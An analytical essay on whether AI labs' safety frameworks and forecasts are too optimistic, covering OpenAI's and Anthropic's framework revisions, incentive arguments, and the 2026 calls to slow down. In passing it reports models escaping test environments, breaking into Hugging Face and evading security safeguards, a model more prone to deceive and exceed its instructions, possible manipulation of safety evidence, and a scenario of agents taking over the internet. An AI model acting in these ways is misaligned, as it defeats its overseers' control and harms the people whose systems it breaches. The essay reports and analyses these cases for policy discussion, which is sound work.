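The review examined OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023, which OpenAI replaced with a second version on April 15, 2025. The new version covers the risk of misaligned models inside the company, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, calls this much better than before. The critique adds that OpenAI still did not specify what level of assurance its safeguards had to reach, so it had not committed itself to much. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

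OpenAI has since become more careful about tests. In August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its Astra model, and it tightened security before settling the question. After the Hugging Face breach, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and that OpenAI needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework. These steps answer part of the criticism, though OpenAI took them only after the model had escaped.

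Anthropic's current policy meets more of the reviewers' demands. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that analyzes the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. When AI systems do much of a developer's safety research, Anthropic recommends that the developer consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

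Anthropic has not met the demand for a limit. It describes its risk reports as quantifying risk, but its policy doesn't require a numerical estimate or set a maximum. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether an assessment is good enough. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other developers already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

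The other companies have also revised their frameworks. In September 2025 DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Collman and colleagues had criticized it for treating such models mainly as something outsiders might misuse. In August 2025 xAI replaced its draft and set a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. However, MASK covers only one set of questions, and the reviewers had already warned against treating it as a general test of honesty.

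### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise to stop. Its original policy included a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had dropped this passage by March 2025, although it still promised to pause if it lacked the required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

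Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Outside these cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause, and it remains free to pause.

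Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is coherent, but every company in a race can make it about its competitors, which gives them all a reason to continue.

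Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse. The change suggests that the earlier promise was too optimistic, at least about what Anthropic could realistically do alone. It is also unusually direct evidence for the argument from incentives, because the lab itself names competition as its reason for weakening a safety rule.

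### Who gains and who pays

A lab that reaches a new level of capability first gets customers, investment and influence. If its model causes a catastrophe, the rest of the world bears nearly all the harm, which economists call an externality. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a company $50 billion and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the release is a bad bargain for the world. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and the release looks very profitable.

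The company in this example has estimated the risk correctly. An externality can lead a lab to take too much risk without any optimism bias, so reckless behavior alone does not show that a lab is too hopeful. To connect incentives with hopeful forecasts, a critic has to explain how the forecasts themselves serve the company.

Collman and colleagues think labs are under pressure to avoid making an honest estimate of total risk, because it would frighten investors and lead policymakers to ask whether the labs should exist. They think this applies even to Anthropic, which talks more openly about catastrophe than most labs. In their view, Anthropic has a further reason not to publish a figure, because its awareness of the danger makes it harder to call the risk negligible.

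Incentives can also favor caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but says a "Race to the Top" counters it. As Anthropic's chief executive, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Investors don't always punish delay either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it put off a model by six weeks in November 2026. Still, a six-week delay sacrifices little, and neither example shows what a company would do if safety required it to give up its lead for years.

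### Four explanations for a hopeful plan

A lab's safety plan may be too optimistic because its staff have made an honest mistake. Alignment is a new problem, and competent people with no stake in the answer could misjudge it.

Selection can produce the same result, because people who think a lab's work is too dangerous tend not to join it, or they leave. If researchers' estimates of a risk were spread evenly between 0 and 40%, the true risk was 20%, and only those with estimates below 20% took the job, the average estimate inside the lab would be 10%, even though nobody had changed their opinion to suit the employer. Selection may also occur among companies, since the one most confident that a model is safe is likely to release it first.

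Strategic optimism is a hopeful forecast that someone makes or keeps because it serves them, whether or not they believe it. One form is motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe what suits them. Leike worried about this at OpenAI when he asked for independent auditors. A researcher might examine a bad test result until a flaw turns up but accept a good one at once, and be sincere throughout. Another form is deliberate understatement, in which a company privately expects worse than it publishes.

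The right remedy depends on the cause. More research would reduce honest error, but it would do little about a lab that already knows the risk is higher than it says. Outside reviewers help counter selection if they don't belong to the group of people who found the work acceptable. They also need access to internal documents to counter deliberate understatement.

### "Error or Lie?"

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) is the best-known attempt to tell these causes apart. It compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects, including railways and bridges, in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. The researchers reasoned that honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates, and should shrink as forecasters learn from experience.

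Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the transport projects studied, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects ran over by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. The study concludes that the best explanation is strategic misrepresentation, or lying, by people who wanted their projects approved.

Some imbalance would arise even among honest forecasters, because costs can rise further than they can fall. If costs followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and varied about as much as they did in this sample, a forecaster who always named the most likely cost would see overruns in about 62% of projects, still well below 86%.

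The inference from one-sided error to lying is weaker. Governments tend to approve projects that look cheap, including many whose costs someone has honestly underestimated, so selection alone can make the finished projects run over budget. Optimism bias can also persist despite experience, as it did among the thesis students Buehler and colleagues studied. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that professionals would not go on making the same mistake for seventy years unless they benefited from it. That is a good argument against innocent error, but people with an incentive not to learn could also repeat the mistake without lying.

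### What the same test would need

To run this test on AI labs, a researcher would need many forecasts, recorded in advance and specific enough to score. The forecasts would have to cover similar tasks over several years to show whether the errors lean one way and whether they shrink. Ideally, the researcher would compare them with forecasts by equally informed people who gain nothing from optimism. To identify deliberate understatement, the researcher would also need the labs' private estimates from the same dates.

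There is little evidence on whether AI labs meet their safety goals on time. OpenAI's four-year goal is a poor test case, because the company closed the team early and never delivered the compute it had pledged. Anthropic has begun to publish dated safety goals. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as its outside bounty hunters did, and said it had "moderate confidence" of finishing by January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, 2026, almost three months early.

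This is one result, and Anthropic both chose the goal and graded itself on it. But the company archives goals that it has substantially changed, and if it keeps doing this, outsiders will be able to count those changes as well as the successes. It would be even more useful if labs gave a probability for each goal.

Forecasts about what models can do are harder to score for bias. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. In 2023, Anthropic made a model's ability to survive and copy itself on its own a trigger for stronger safeguards, then decided in 2024 that this had been too strict. The 2023 rule may have been an honest error on the side of caution, or the 2024 judgment may have been a convenient reason to relax it. It is unclear from the published text which is true.

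The most important forecast is the chance of catastrophe, and experience provides very little evidence about it until it is too late. Suppose a lab puts the risk at 1% a year and a critic puts it at 10%. A year without a catastrophe is 99% likely if the lab is right and 90% likely if the critic is, so one such year favors the lab's estimate by only 1.1 to 1.

Collman and colleagues write several times that the gaps in the frameworks are "not a coincidence", but they also admit that they "can only guess" at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism behind them. The evidence supports this admission better than it supports the suggestion that the gaps are deliberate. The gaps are visible in the documents, and the labs plainly have motives to leave them there, but those motives don't prove intent, and the labs' public warnings about catastrophe make simple concealment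 a less convincing explanation.

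## The labs' 2026 calls to slow down

At the start of 2026, some researchers thought the optimists had been right. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress in alignment research. A month earlier, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. By September, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the whole industry to slow down.

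### The case that alignment was easier than feared

Like Leike in 2022, Garriga-Alonso thought that models pick up human values from text during pretraining, the first stage of training. He also thought developers could fail at alignment many times and recover, because no new model would suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons were that new models need too much capital for that, that they improve slowly during training, and that progress so far had been very smooth. If he is right, Yudkowsky's first critical try may never come. Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected and was hopeful about using weaker, aligned models to watch over stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also said that basic versions of this method had worked better than he expected.

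Leike, by then at Anthropic, replied that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman, the same warning he had given in 2022. Greenblatt expected many methods to break down once models were superhuman. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thought safe AI was possible but that companies would not build it without regulation. They would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

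Dalrymple's revision from 45% to 6.5% cuts his odds of extinction by a factor of about 12, so the evidence behind it should be about 12 times as likely in a world where humanity survives AI as in one where it doesn't. Good behavior by today's models is weaker evidence than that, since Yudkowsky also expected many of the worst problems to appear only later. Smooth progress is stronger evidence, because it affects whether people will have time to correct mistakes. Still, Dalrymple now evidently thinks he was too pessimistic, and some of the labs' critics could be too pessimistic as well.

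### What Pachocki and Amodei conceded

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On September 6, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Pachocki expected progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, with further jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. He thought the central difficulty of alignment was generalization, which means getting a model to keep acting on its learned values in situations unlike its training. Developers can reward good behavior, but how well this works depends on how many situations the training covers. They can also draw on the values in the better parts of human text, but later training on very hard goals can teach a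 model to bend those values to suit the goal. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory to predict which values will survive, so it depends on monitoring. Pachocki said that its main monitoring method was becoming less reliable.

He wanted governments or auditors to enforce shared safety standards that a company would have to meet before continuing development. Until these standards existed, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also said that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own "as needed", but did not specify what would trigger this.

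Six days later, Amodei (2026) made a similar concession in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, doing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

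Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

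He also defended not having slowed down earlier. He argued that researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of 2023, and compared the attempt to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now, he said, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers today have far more realistic failures to study. But more time in 2023 would probably have been worth something, since Christiano had described plenty of useful alignment research in 2022 and OpenAI assumed in its 2023 plan that four years of such work could solve the problem.

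Both men accepted the charge about timing, saying that safety work was not on course to keep up with capabilities at the current speed. This is close to what critics had said for years. Neither man accepted that the labs could not solve alignment.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

Pachocki remained hopeful about OpenAI's method. He listed "building an automated AI researcher" as part of the company's first priority, so that people could work with it on alignment. OpenAI said in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target date is 20 months after Leike had expected to mostly finish an automated alignment researcher, though the two goals are not identical.

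Pachocki defends this approach by arguing that alignment has tended to advance with AI in general. For instance, training on human feedback made early assistants possible, and reasoning models gave researchers written reasoning to monitor. He also thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, which he calls the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. These are reasons to want an automated researcher, but they don't show that people will be able to check its work. The August studies of automated alignment research did not settle that question either.

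He says OpenAI steers its research toward recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he does not claim that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice. In this respect the plan is a response to rivals, and better forecasts alone would not change it.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, between the two essays. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because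 they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Most of this is about incentives. People who see a danger clearly but go ahead because they fear a worse competitor may be too optimistic about what they can do, but they are not too optimistic about AI.

The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) also quotes Coxon as writing that executives "express fear privately" but phrase things for the press "to sound sensible". If so, they have been deliberately understating the danger, a form of strategic optimism. This is one former employee's account, and he had joined Anthropic only in July. But senior people at the company agreed with much of what he wrote, and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

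Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and shares responsibility for producing its alignment plan, went further. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was making an honest effort but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Yudkowsky had complained four years earlier that nobody had a credible plan.

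They differed more over what to do. Coxon thought the situation might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, and that private companies should not decide by themselves to enter this stage. Amodei wanted companies to keep building at a slower pace.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, found this unpersuasive while granting that Amodei believed what he wrote. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." The company made a record-breaking debut on the Nasdaq in November. Karpf is right that the concern did not stop the sale, but that is weak evidence about what Amodei expects from AI. A person who thought AI very dangerous and Anthropic safer than its rivals would want the money too. The sale did, however, bring in shareholders who may object to slowing down.

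### The shelved model

OpenAI's actions that month were some evidence against the charge of optimism bias. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet.

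Giving up a finished product is expensive for a company in a close race. Motivated reasoning could have led OpenAI to find fault with the tests or decide that the model's failures did not matter in practice. OpenAI did neither, so the claim that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns is false.

But the tests had given a clear warning. Optimism bias does more harm when a result is ambiguous or when a model passes a test it should have failed, and this case is little evidence of how OpenAI would act in those situations. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but objected that a private business should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

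### Slowing down without stopping

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei explains why he still thinks Anthropic should build powerful AI. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", though they can never remove it. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

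Anthropic also took some steps on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for blocking misuse, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But in September he had said that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year. The delay may weaken Anthropic's competitive position and still provide little of the time he thinks alignment needs.

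Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If each model does 90 days of research before its successor is ready, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 16%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by at most 67 to 100%. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working in the meantime. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment that Anthropic might extend. A few weeks earlier, the company had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its research, so the speed limit was already relevant.

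Anthropic's CEO wants Congress to impose risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on the whole industry, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. The same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

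Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this program but complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the view that good engineering and moderate caution are enough. He says Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing to the frontier to set a good example there.

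Amodei does give a good argument that the risk can be changed, and Greenblatt agrees that it is "very elastic to how much people try". But even with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, Greenblatt expects existential risk from misalignment to fall only to about 7%, which few people would call very small. To show that our choices can make the risk very small, Amodei needs some reason to think that alignment will work on systems smarter than the people overseeing them. His own head of alignment science says that Anthropic has no plan for this. Mowshowitz's complaint is fair on this point, and a charge of optimism bias depends on it.

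### The accusation of hype

Many people instead accuse the labs of exaggerating the danger. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes several versions of this charge and considers all of them clearly false. In one, the warnings are advertising, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to handle a business's paperwork. In another, talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which big companies frighten lawmakers into writing rules that shut out smaller competitors.

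Alexander first replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues polled 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander also mentions people who gave up money to speak out, including Coxon, who probably lost millions of dollars in equity. Coxon left before any of it had vested, paddo notes, so he gave up shares he had yet to earn.

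Alexander then points out that the labs' leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He held this belief years before he founded Anthropic, so commercial interest in the company cannot have produced it.

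Finally, Alexander says this would be an incredibly dumb corporate plot. The response to Coxon's resignation supports him. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own admissions while promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A company that wanted mild, protective regulation would take a considerable risk by encouraging such a bill.

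These replies are stronger against the idea that the labs invented the danger than against Karpf, who already accepts that Amodei is sincere. Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which could easily comply with rules requiring practices it has already adopted. Amodei's position on liability makes that benefit less likely to be his motive. He says that complying with a federal safety law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to impose stricter rules in most areas. A company trying to avoid regulation would normally ask for protection from both lawsuits and stricter state rules.

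### What the warnings imply about strategic optimism

Public warnings are good evidence that the labs aren't deliberately understating the risks, which would be the simplest form of strategic optimism. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, a number no company would choose to reassure people.

The calls to slow down are much weaker evidence of how a lab views itself than of how it views AI. Weinstein's students knew that people get divorced but thought it was less likely to happen to them than to their classmates. A lab can likewise be gloomy about AI and too hopeful about its own plan. The forecast that serves Anthropic best is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and a frightening account of what its rivals might do makes that forecast more attractive. Amodei may be right, and he appears to believe it. But his warnings about AI in general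 are not evidence for that forecast, and neither are Alexander's replies, which defend the labs' honesty about the size of the danger.

The accusations of hype and of false hope can also both be true of one company. It could exaggerate how soon its models will transform business while understating how likely it is to lose control of them. To find out, someone would have to compare what its executives say in public with what they write to one another. Embedded evaluators might eventually be able to do this, which would test Coxon's claim about private fear. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent for long, because he expects them to apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn.
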